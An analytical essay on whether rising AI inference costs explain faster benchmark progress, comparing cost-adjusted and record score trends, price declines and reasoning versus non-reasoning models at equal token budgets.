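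In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes inference that companies use to serve users from inference that they use within a training programme. His argument about recurring costs applies to the first kind, and only until a cheaper successor arrives. If the price of reaching a given score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, as Denain roughly estimates, a 30-fold increase in cost disappears in between one and a half and just over two years. By then the newest models may be writing longer answers again, so the record score would stay expensive while earlier records became cheap to match.

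## The case that higher costs reflect larger tasks and soon fall

A model can cost more per task without becoming worse value. Ryan Greenblatt argues in a Redwood Research post on inference scaling that costs have risen mainly because models now take on larger tasks, which would cost more whoever did them. Epoch AI's Denain argues that a new capability is expensive only at first. If either is right, Ord's worry about a cost that recurs with every answer is much weaker.

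### Longer tasks cost more whoever does them

Greenblatt's case rests on a diagram that plots the length of task a model can manage against its budget, with both axes logarithmic. Human labour appears as a straight line with a slope of 1, because task length is measured by the time people take, so twice the budget buys twice the hours. A model's curve starts out roughly parallel to that line, meaning that its cost grows in proportion to task length and stays at about the same share of human cost. Beyond some length the curve flattens, and each further gain requires a much larger increase in spending. A more capable model's cost stays proportional up to longer tasks, and is also somewhat lower over that range.

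Greenblatt drew the curves from invented data to illustrate the shape he expects. He reasons that a bigger software project requires writing more code. A model could in principle answer a numerical mathematics problem in a single token, but he still expects harder problems to take more computation, roughly in proportion to the time a human would need.

He suggests that in the stretch of poor returns, doubling the length of a task whose results are easy to check might take eight times the computation. The table below uses that figure with invented prices. A person costs $100 an hour, and both models cost $5 per hour of human work along the proportional stretch, which ends at one hour for the older model and eight hours for the newer one.

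| Time a person needs | Human cost | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $100 | $5 (5%) | $5 (5%) |
| 2 hours | $200 | $40 (20%) | $10 (5%) |
| 4 hours | $400 | $320 (80%) | $20 (5%) |
| 8 hours | $800 | $2,560 (320%) | $40 (5%) |

Each model's cost rises in proportion to task length up to a certain point. At that point, the older model does a one-hour task for $5 and the newer one does an eight-hour task for $40. Spending per task is eight times higher, as it might be with inference scaling, but the task is also eight times as long, so the cost relative to a person's pay is the same. For $40, the older model could only do two-hour tasks, and getting it to do an eight-hour task would cost more than three times what a person would be paid for it.

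In February 2026 Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 had come from longer proportional stretches. He made an exception for gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, where he thought some of the key advances had probably come from making good use of far more computation relative to human cost.

### What measured curves look like

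Ord had already framed much the same test in terms of hourly cost, although he took METR's data as moderate evidence that this cost was rising. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, he compared Greenblatt's diagram with METR's published curves. The early part of some curves was even better than in Greenblatt's diagram, with task length growing as roughly the fifth power of spending. Over that range, a model becomes cheaper relative to a person as tasks get longer.

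Other features fitted the diagram less well. Apart from o1-preview, which was worse throughout, the OpenAI models' curves crossed, so a newer model could cost more than an older one at some task lengths. Ord also noted that the point where a model is cheapest per hour of human work can be more expensive for a newer model, even when its curve is better everywhere.

Greenblatt replied that METR's curves don't show the best a model can do on each budget. METR had given each agent a large budget and worked out what it would have scored if stopped early. An agent that leaves part of the task until its budget has nearly run out, as GPT-5 did, looks much worse at low cost than it might if it had been set up for a small budget. Ord accepted the point, which weakens his evidence from the crossings, but Greenblatt's curves still have no measurements to support them.

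Later work supports the bend more clearly than the proportional stretch. In July 2026, METR (2026) compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then ran agents on the same problem, starting from a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR retested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains and beat people at small budgets, but fell behind at larger ones. Even after METR had spent more than $10,000, the budget above which people were better value was at most about $3,000.

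The newer models stayed competitive with people for longer, as expected from Greenblatt's diagram. But the test matches the diagram imperfectly, because the agents worked on one problem on which further improvement kept getting harder, rather than on separate tasks of different lengths, and because experiments on rented chips made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR's figure for humans is also very uncertain.

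Cunningham (2026) proposes a sharper bend in *Expenditure on Agents*. As a broad generalisation, he writes, agents can either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. If that is right, developers can't gain much by spending far past a model's bend, and most new records must come from models whose bend comes later.

The token tests by McFadyen and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, but also with another. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models (Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5) stopped improving at smaller budgets than most later models did. The later models may have longer proportional stretches, or they may only be better at using large budgets to solve problems, which Greenblatt would count as inference scaling. Telling these apart requires knowing the cost of having a human solve each problem, which a curve of scores against tokens doesn't include.

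### Why a new capability gets cheaper

Denain accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and that the first model to complete them can be expensive to run. But he objects that Ord's analysis of agent costs included only models that were state of the art at release, so it couldn't show how cheap the same capability became afterwards. He describes several ways the cost falls.

One way to lower the cost is distillation, which trains smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. The computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses, so a model that uses a tenth as many can write the same chain of thought for about a tenth of the cost.

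Models can also reason in fewer tokens. Each token takes one forward pass (one run through the network), and models have rapidly become better at solving problems in a single pass. Newer models may therefore be able to skip steps that older models had to write out. Denain warns that this could require larger models, which would raise the cost per token and offset part of the saving.

Better software lowers the cost of each token without changing what the model writes. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than writing them one at a time. Other methods target the key-value cache, which stores results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for every new token. The cache grows with the chain of thought, so long reasoning takes up a lot of memory. Developers can compress the cache, move part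 of it to cheaper memory, or have the model read only some of it for each token.

Newer chips also make each calculation cheaper, and they may help more than their raw arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so they don't show how far the cost of a task fell.

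These savings multiply. If distillation, shorter reasoning, better software and better chips each cut costs by 44% in a year, the total cost would fall about tenfold, the top of Denain's range of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) later estimated a 13-fold fall.

Denain gives the example of an AI that can perfectly replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, initially at a cost of $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell fivefold each year, the job would still cost $2,000 after two years. Citing Greenblatt, Denain notes that the initial price relative to the cost of hiring a person also matters. If a developer would charge $20,000, the AI would be too expensive at launch but would become cheaper than the developer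 within about five to seven months.

Buyers' own costs may not fall this way. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Both findings could hold if buyers keep switching to models that reason at greater length instead of choosing the cheapest model that could do the job.

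### The FrontierMath comparison

Denain's measured example is the FrontierMath comparison described earlier. GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort matched the score of o4-mini at high effort, roughly 27%, with about 5 million output tokens instead of 43 million and at a third of the cost. A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall over a year, which is the bottom of Denain's range.

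In this example, the entire saving came from using fewer tokens. Better chips and software may have made tokens cheaper to produce over those eight months, but GPT-5.2's higher price per token more than cancelled any such saving. The example also doesn't illustrate distillation into a smaller model, since the newer model cost more per token.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer output tokens per solved task on four of six benchmarks. They found no significant saving on the other two, including FrontierMath, which seems to contradict Denain. But they had only 12 FrontierMath problems and ran every model at high effort, while Denain let the newer model use a low setting because that was enough to match the older one's score. A user who needs only the old score can therefore save a great deal, while a developer who runs each new model at full effort to set a record may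 save nothing.

The scores also predate the benchmark correction reported in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Corrected scores might differ from 27%, and the saving could change if the corrections affected the two models differently.

### Where cheap models may fall short

Denain doubts that costs can keep falling this fast. Below some size, a model probably can't be a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem to fail more easily when a task differs from what they were trained on. They tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so a cheap model that matches an older model's benchmark record may not match it on real work.

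Ruiloba Portilla's results are a reason to expect the gap to be widest on long tasks. Larger models gained more from each extra token on harder, longer tasks, while smaller models gained more on easier ones. Cutting training computation by a factor of ten required about 25 times as much inference computation. A small model can therefore lose part of its price advantage by needing more tokens, especially on the long tasks that matter most to Greenblatt's argument.

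### Why neither argument establishes a speed-up

A steady cost ratio is compatible with a time horizon that doubles every seven months throughout, or with one that doubles every seven months until 2024 and every three months afterwards. If the ratio stayed the same through both periods, higher spending relative to human pay can't explain a speed-up in the record, but evidence for the speed-up has to come from other data.

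The ratio also has to be steady both before and after the bend, whereas Greenblatt's judgement concerns 2025. In the invented example used with the break-even formula, record scores rose by 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after it, and a tenfold increase in cost was worth 7 points. Suppose models had been getting ten times cheaper each year relative to people before the bend, and then the ratio stopped falling. At a constant ratio, scores would have risen by 15 points a year in both periods. The whole speed-up in the record would have come from developers no longer giving up 7 points a year to lower costs.

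Denain's argument has a similar gap, because a capability that later becomes cheap may still have been very expensive to reach. METR notes, quoting Gundlach and colleagues, that old records can become cheap to match while each new one requires more spending. In that case, the trend in records includes every point gained through the extra spending.

Falling prices show that models are improving at constant cost, and Denain's estimate gives a rough idea of how fast. If a tenfold increase in spending adds 7 points, a 5-fold to 10-fold yearly fall in price is equivalent to a gain of about 5 to 7 points a year. That is less than half the rate at which the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen since April 2024. If a tenfold increase adds 15 points, a tenfold yearly fall in price would match the record's whole rise. In either case, Denain's FrontierMath results can't show a speed-up,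 because both date from after the bend.

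## The case that the best and the affordable have moved at different speeds

Falling prices show that the scores available at a fixed cost are rising, but not whether they are rising as fast as the record scores. Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT measured both rates in *The Price of Progress*, published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose only about half as fast when the cost of running the test was held constant. The record-holding model also became several times more expensive to run each year, while the price of matching an old record fell steeply.

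### From token prices to the cost of a test

Benchmark scores are rarely published with the cost of the run, so Gundlach and colleagues had to reconstruct it. They collected token prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's website, dating from April 2024 to November 2025, and used the cheapest provider for each model. Epoch AI's benchmark database gave them each model's score and the number of tokens it had read and written, including hidden reasoning. They multiplied the token counts by the prices to get the cost of a run on GPQA Diamond, a mock AIME or SWE-bench Verified.

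The dataset includes a new data point for each time a model's price changed. It has 138 points covering 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 points covering 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

Their main analysis keeps only the models on the cost-score frontier. They dropped a model if an earlier one had scored higher for less money, because a buyer who cares about cost would never choose it. This filter is reasonable, but the first models in the data have no predecessors to beat them, so it removes poor-value models mostly from later dates and probably makes progress look somewhat faster.

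### The trend with and without cost

Gundlach and colleagues then fitted two equations to the same models:

logit(score) = α + β·t

logit(score) = α + β′·t + β_p·log(cost)

Here t is the date in years. In the first equation, β is the yearly trend in scores without adjusting for cost. In the second, β_p measures how scores rise with cost, and β′ is the yearly trend among models that cost the same to run. This is the break-even formula in different notation, with β′ as the fixed-cost trend. The gap between β and β′ equals β_p times the yearly growth of log cost in the sample.

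The logit of a score is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of questions the model gets right. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, and a score of 80% has one of about 1.4. Each percentage point adds more to the logit near 0% and 100%, where further points are harder to gain.

For frontier models on GPQA Diamond, the estimated yearly gain was 1.30 in log-odds without controlling for cost and 0.68 with cost held constant. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. A score of 80% would rise to 94% and 89%, respectively. Holding cost constant therefore removes fewer percentage points from a year's progress when the starting score is higher.

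That difference reflects model size as well as answer length, because larger models also cost more and the regression doesn't separate the two. The regression also doesn't show that spending caused the gain, since the models that cost most to run may also have had the best training.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared how fast record-setting models improved with how fast models improved at constant cost. Record-setting models improved 48% faster on GPQA Diamond, but only 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% on AIME. At those rates, a gain that took record-setting models two years would take about three years at constant cost on GPQA Diamond, and about two years and three months on the other two tests.

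They suggest that AIME and SWE-bench Verified benefited more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of running a model. This seems to conflict with Ord's analysis of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which longer answers accounted for 92% of the gain on mock AIME. The two findings may be compatible, because Ord measured answer length in tokens while the MIT regressions control for cost in dollars. A small reasoning model can write a very long answer cheaply and beat a larger, more expensive model that doesn't reason. If the data include enough such models, cost predicts AIME scores poorly, and controlling for it barely changes the trend. Long answers could therefore have been essential to progress on AIME even though buyers paid little extra for them.

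### The best score within a budget

Their other method needs no regression. They set a limit on the cost of a run and plotted the best score any model had reached within it by each date. On GPQA Diamond, progress under a limit slowed and then plateaued, while the best score without a limit kept rising. On AIME, the limit made almost no difference.

The plateau is weaker evidence than the regression. The curve rises only when someone releases a cheap model that beats the last one and Epoch AI tests it, so a flat stretch within 20 months of data could be a gap between releases. A real slowdown at low cost would still be consistent with the token tests by McFadyen and colleagues, who warn that evaluations with small budgets may miss some of newer models' progress. However, their budgets are measured in tokens rather than dollars, so the comparison is inexact.

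More recent data from another field show no plateau. Zhang, Toomey and Jang (2026), in *Razavi-Bench*, tested 73 models on 50 questions about analog circuits, three times each. In December 2025 the best score was between 70% and 80%, and a model in that range cost $2.41 for the whole test. By November 2026, a model scoring about 88% cost less than $3. The score available on roughly the same budget had risen by 8 to 18 points in eleven months, while the best score had risen by 18 to 28 points, to 98%. Affordable capability was still improving, but at about half the speed of peak capability.

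### Why records cost more while scores get cheaper

To measure how the price of a fixed score changed, Gundlach and colleagues reversed the regression to predict log cost from score and date. Among frontier models, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). They summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year, somewhat below Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 13-fold. Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark.

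Both figures can be true because they track different scores. Suppose last year's record cost $100 to reach. If the price of a fixed score falls fivefold in a year, matching that record now costs $20. If the cost of record-holding models triples over the same year, the new record costs $300. Someone satisfied with last year's best model saves 80%, while someone who always buys the best pays three times as much. The new record now costs 15 times as much as matching the old one, because the fivefold fall and the threefold rise multiply.

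The circuit questions show the same pattern over a few months:

| Score | Lowest cost when first reached | Lowest cost in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% | $2.41 (December 2025) | $0.93 |
| At least 80% | $19.27 (February 2026) | $2.73 |
| At least 90% | $79.33 (June 2026) | $4.77 |

The cost of reaching a new level rose 33-fold in six months, and the cost of reaching 90% then fell 17-fold in five months. Zhang and colleagues applied list prices from November 2026 to every model, so the falls in the table come from newer models and exclude any price cuts on old ones.

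However, a new record doesn't have to cost more than the last. Gemini 4 Carbon, which holds the top score, costs about $28 for the whole test, roughly a third of the cost of reaching 90% in June. Some recent Claude models cost more than twice as much as Gemini 4 Carbon and score no higher. The yearly rise of 3 to 18 times covers the period up to November 2025 and may not have continued at that rate.

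Zhang and colleagues also looked at individual questions that both older and newer models answered with full marks. The median cost of such an answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents. On any given question the cost rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. The savings came from cheaper models that became able to answer questions that once needed an expensive one.

A buyer therefore has to switch models to benefit, and price indices support this. Zhu found that posted prices for the same models fell by only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu's index that adjusts for the rising capability of the models on sale fell by about 40% a year, with an interval from 10% to 59%. This is still far less than the 80–90% a year that Gundlach and colleagues report. Part of the difference is that Zhu's index measures the price per token, while Gundlach and colleagues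 track the models that were the best value at each date and count the whole cost of a run.

Their results depend heavily on that choice. When they included every model, the yearly fall shrank to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and 7.0-fold on AIME. They argue that developers also optimise models for speed and other tasks, so a model that is poor value on one benchmark may still be worth buying. The frontier is the right group to follow when measuring affordable capability, but its rate of improvement applies only to buyers who keep switching to the best-value model.

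Prices also fell at very different rates for different scores. Gundlach and colleagues grouped the GPQA Diamond results by score and found that the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The 31-fold figure may rest on very little data. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues mention in an earlier LessWrong post about the project that one way of constructing the frontier left just two points in the group above 70%.

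### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Part of the fall in prices came from cheaper computing and part from thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues start with the fall in prices for open-weight models, divide out the improvement in hardware, and attribute the rest to algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and distillation. They estimate the effect of competition from the gap between closed and open models. The last row below approximates this effect by dividing the first row by the second.

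| Yearly factor (90% interval) | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall, all frontier models | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Price fall, open-weight frontier models | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The estimated effect of algorithms is similar on the two benchmarks, but the estimated effect of competition differs. On GPQA Diamond, open-weight models became cheaper almost as fast as frontier models in general, so competition can explain little of the price decline. On AIME, the gap between the two rates is wide, but the intervals overlap, so these data can't establish that competition mattered there either. The clearest sign of competition is a sudden price drop among closed models scoring 40–60% on GPQA Diamond, with no matching drop among open ones.

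The hardware figure is also less certain than it appears in the table, because Gundlach and colleagues treat it as known exactly. They assume the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, a factor of 1.43. But they cite an Epoch AI comparison of chips, with server costs included and inflation removed, in which performance per dollar rises 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic share on GPQA Diamond from 3.2 to 3.5.

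Newer data point the other way. Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of the MIT price data come from that faster period. If hardware had halved the cost of inference each year, the algorithmic share would be 2.3. That is probably too low, because companies kept running models on older chips long after they started buying new ones.

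All of these values fall well inside the interval, and the choice of models matters more. The threefold estimate covers only the best open models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. Adjusting for hardware lowers the factor to 0.85, which would mean that the typical open model needed slightly more computation each year to reach the same score.

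*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could accelerate itself, and uses the GPQA Diamond figure as its main estimate of how fast AI becomes cheaper to run. Because the figure comes from a few open models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers the estimate to about 2.5-fold a year. Uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the model's result.

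### How far the result can be trusted

The finding that progress on GPQA Diamond is half as fast at constant cost comes from the whole cost-score frontier, which includes many cheap models that never held a record. Gundlach and colleagues ran the same pair of regressions on the record-holders alone, and on GPQA Diamond the trend did not slow when they added price. Taken at face value, that contradicts the idea that much of the record's progress came from rising costs.

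It is probably weak evidence either way, because only 5 to 7 models held the record on each benchmark. The second equation has three unknowns, which leaves only two to four degrees of freedom for estimating the error. Date and price also move together among record-holders, since each new one tends to be more expensive than the last. If every record-holder cost exactly five times as much as the one a year earlier, date alone and price alone would explain the gain equally well. The wider frontier sample has less of this problem because it includes cheap new models alongside expensive old ones. That makes the halving more credible as a description of the frontier, but it doesn't settle how much the record itself depends on cost.

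A model whose price changed three times contributes several data points with identical scores. The regressions treat these points as independent, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

Saturation affects GPQA Diamond most. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI is progressing faster than the evaluations used to measure it, and a test on which the best models score close to the maximum can distort the comparison in either direction. In percentage points, the record score can rise little further, so cheaper models catch up whether or not their underlying ability does. The logit scale magnifies small differences near the top. On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, one more correct answer adds 0.02 to the logit of a model at 50% and about 0.11 for a model at 95%.

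On the circuit benchmark, the gain at a budget of roughly $3 was 44–64% of the record's gain when measured in points, but only 22–35% on the logit scale, which gives much more weight to the record's climb towards 98%. An estimate of "half speed" near the top of a benchmark therefore depends on the choice of scale as well as on the models.

SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three tests to paid work, but its evidence is the weakest. Only 13 points lie on its frontier. The estimated price fall is 4.7-fold a year, with an interval from 0.7 to 32, which includes the possibility that prices rose. Gundlach and colleagues called this trend uncertain in a 2025 workshop version of their paper. The cost estimates are also rougher, because coding agents reread a lot of stored text at a discount and the researchers had to apply current discounts to past runs. The 12% gap between record-setting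 and cost-adjusted progress on SWE-bench Verified rests on too little data to establish that software avoided the slowdown found on GPQA Diamond.

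## Reasoning and non-reasoning models at equal tokens

Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its predecessor at equal tokens, but he had only one result for the older model, so he couldn't show what it would have scored if it had written as much as its successor. Other researchers have tried to find this out, usually by giving a non-reasoning model many attempts at a question until its total tokens match one long answer from a reasoning model. The result depends heavily on whether anyone can tell which attempt is right.

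### Controlling how much a model writes

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced budget forcing, which controls how long a reasoning model thinks. The model produces a special marker when it finishes thinking and begins its answer. To shorten the thinking, the researchers insert the marker early, so the model has to answer with what it has worked out so far. To lengthen it, they block the marker and add the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also uses a stricter version that keeps blocking the marker and adding "Wait" until the thinking reaches an exact number of tokens.

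To measure how thinking length affects accuracy, researchers have to set the length themselves, because the length a model chooses depends on how well its attempt is going. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers until they got one below a length limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that short answers came mostly from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contained mistakes and backtracking. Comparing a model's short answers with its long ones would therefore make longer thinking look harmful.

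A second design turns the thinking off. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled in the thinking section with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its solution, where it could still reason. Newer models can also reason elsewhere. With thinking disabled on FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 used its Python tool as a notepad, writing long comments and running trivial code. A fair test has to include the tokens used for reasoning outside the thinking section.

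### One long answer or sixteen short ones

The third design uses repeated attempts. Suppose a reasoning model writes 16,000 tokens per question and gets 60% right, while a non-reasoning model writes 1,000 tokens per attempt and has a 10% chance of answering correctly each time. Sixteen of these attempts use as many output tokens as one answer from the reasoning model. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

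This quantity is called pass@16. In general, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To reduce noise, researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each question before averaging. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%.

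In the example, the non-reasoning model scores 81% and the reasoning model 60%, but the non-reasoning model gives its user sixteen answers, and on average fewer than two are right. A checker, such as a program that runs tests on code or verifies a formal proof, can find a right one. Without a checker, a user who picks an answer at random is right only 10% of the time.

Majority voting and best-of-n can partly substitute for a checker. Majority voting takes the most common answer. Two correct attempts are enough if all the wrong answers differ, but not if three attempts make the same mistake. Best-of-n picks the answer that scores highest on a measure such as the model's own confidence or the rating of a second model trained to judge answers. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) tests voting and a judging model, and uses a checker that never errs as the upper bound for judges.

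The 81% also assumes that the model has a 10% chance of solving each question. A model that always solves one question in ten and never solves the others has the same accuracy, but its pass@16 is still 10%. Extra attempts help only on questions that the model solves some of the time.

Ma and colleagues measured how much scores drop without a checker. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, with thinking on and off under the same token limit per attempt. AMC is an easier contest than AIME.

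| Test and token limit | Thinking | At least one attempt right (pass@k) | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | On | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | Off | 77.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | On | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | Off | 53.7% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | On | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | Off | 95.0% | 77.5% |

Turning thinking off raised the AIME 2025 score by almost 14 points with a perfect checker, but by only 3 points, or one question out of 30, with a vote.

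### What the same model gains from thinking

Thinking can lower the score when tokens are tightly limited. With 700 tokens per question on AMC 2023, the model Ma and colleagues tested got 51.3% right with thinking off and 28.9% with it on, probably because it often ran out of tokens before the thinking had produced anything useful. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking gave better results on a single attempt, but the model did better without it when a perfect checker could choose from two or more attempts. On formal proofs, where software can check every attempt, repeated attempts without thinking were as accurate as thinking and used a quarter of the output tokens.

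The model keeps its reasoning training whether thinking is on or off, so Ma and colleagues also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model with the same architecture. With thinking off, the reasoning model still clearly beat it on AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On AMC and a set of olympiad problems, the ordinary model caught up when it had enough attempts. Reasoning training had apparently improved the model's short answers on some tests, although this comparison didn't equalise tokens.

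### Matching a reasoning model with its predecessor

Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to reason, using 1,000 questions with chains of thought written by a Gemini model. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. They then used budget forcing to stop the model from ending its thinking, which raised the score to 56.7%, or two more questions out of 30. The gains levelled off by the sixth time they did this, and doing it too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

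They then gave the original model up to 64 attempts per question and took a majority vote, but it never matched the trained model. So without a checker, training helped more than repetition on these problems.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, at equal total tokens. It uses pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct, as if a perfect checker chose among them. On MATH-500, a sample of the MATH problems, the reasoning and non-reasoning models scored about the same. The reasoning models did better on AIME 2024, and their lead was larger on AIME 2025.

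The gap might have widened because the AIME problems require more reasoning, or because the non-reasoning models had seen more of the older problems in training. Shojaee and colleagues note that people scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while the models scored lower. That suggests the newer test wasn't harder and that the models had an advantage on the older one. If so, the tie on MATH-500 may understate what reasoning training adds on unfamiliar problems.

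"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size, to avoid problems that might have been in the models' training data. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At equal tokens, the non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, even though they had plenty left.

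Total failure on very large puzzles shows little about reasoning. A 12-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 4,095 moves, so at ten tokens per move the solution alone would use about 41,000 of the 64,000 tokens allowed. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, is impossible with six or more pairs. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, or 255 moves, where it probably didn't run out of tokens. The reasoning models' advantage on medium puzzles doesn't depend on the large ones.

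Reasoning models can make repeated attempts too. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a smaller model trained to imitate R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME 2025. All three did better when they made independent attempts and took a majority vote than when each attempt built on the previous ones. A reasoning model might therefore do better with 16,000 tokens split among several chains of moderate length than with one long chain. If so, tests that allow repeated attempts only for the non-reasoning model would understate how much reasoning training adds.

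### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The paper argues that reinforcement learning mostly made these models more likely to solve problems they could already solve occasionally, such as by raising the success rate from one in 200 attempts to one in two, without widening the range of problems they could solve.

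In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the accuracy of a single answer and slightly reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at all.

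With so many attempts, some right answers will be lucky guesses. AIME has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses, the most attempts Yue and colleagues used on that test, would include the right answer about 64% of the time. They therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME 2024 questions. The base model had at least one valid solution on five of the six questions they could judge clearly. They found the same pattern on code, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

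*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the pattern to how the training works. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful reasoning, so it has nothing to strengthen when the model never solves a problem. Training also makes the model's attempts more alike, which can eliminate rare solutions. The paper argues that training can extend a model's range if it adds some outside structure, such as a sequence of gradually harder problems. Imitating a stronger model can also extend the range. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested.

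The finding may not apply to the largest training runs, because Yue and colleagues studied open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Denain of Epoch AI thinks that more reinforcement learning does let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference, though largely by enabling them to use longer outputs.

Whether the ability is new matters less for a comparison at equal tokens. If the base and trained models write equally long answers, each gets one attempt per question, and the trained model scores 28% to the base model's 10%. The base model needs a checker and many times as many tokens to overtake it. If training makes answers ten times longer, the base model gets ten attempts for each one by the trained model, and it might win if a checker is available. Yue and colleagues equalised attempts rather than tokens, so their results don't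 settle which model is better on a fixed token budget. They do show that a model can improve greatly at a fixed answer length without learning to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

### Where more thinking helps

Reasoning models do better on most benchmarks. When Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models in 2025, the reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of benchmarks and gained more than 5 points on most of the rest. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was little better than GPT-4o at personal writing and text editing. These comparisons let the reasoning models use more tokens, so the gains would probably be smaller at equal tokens.

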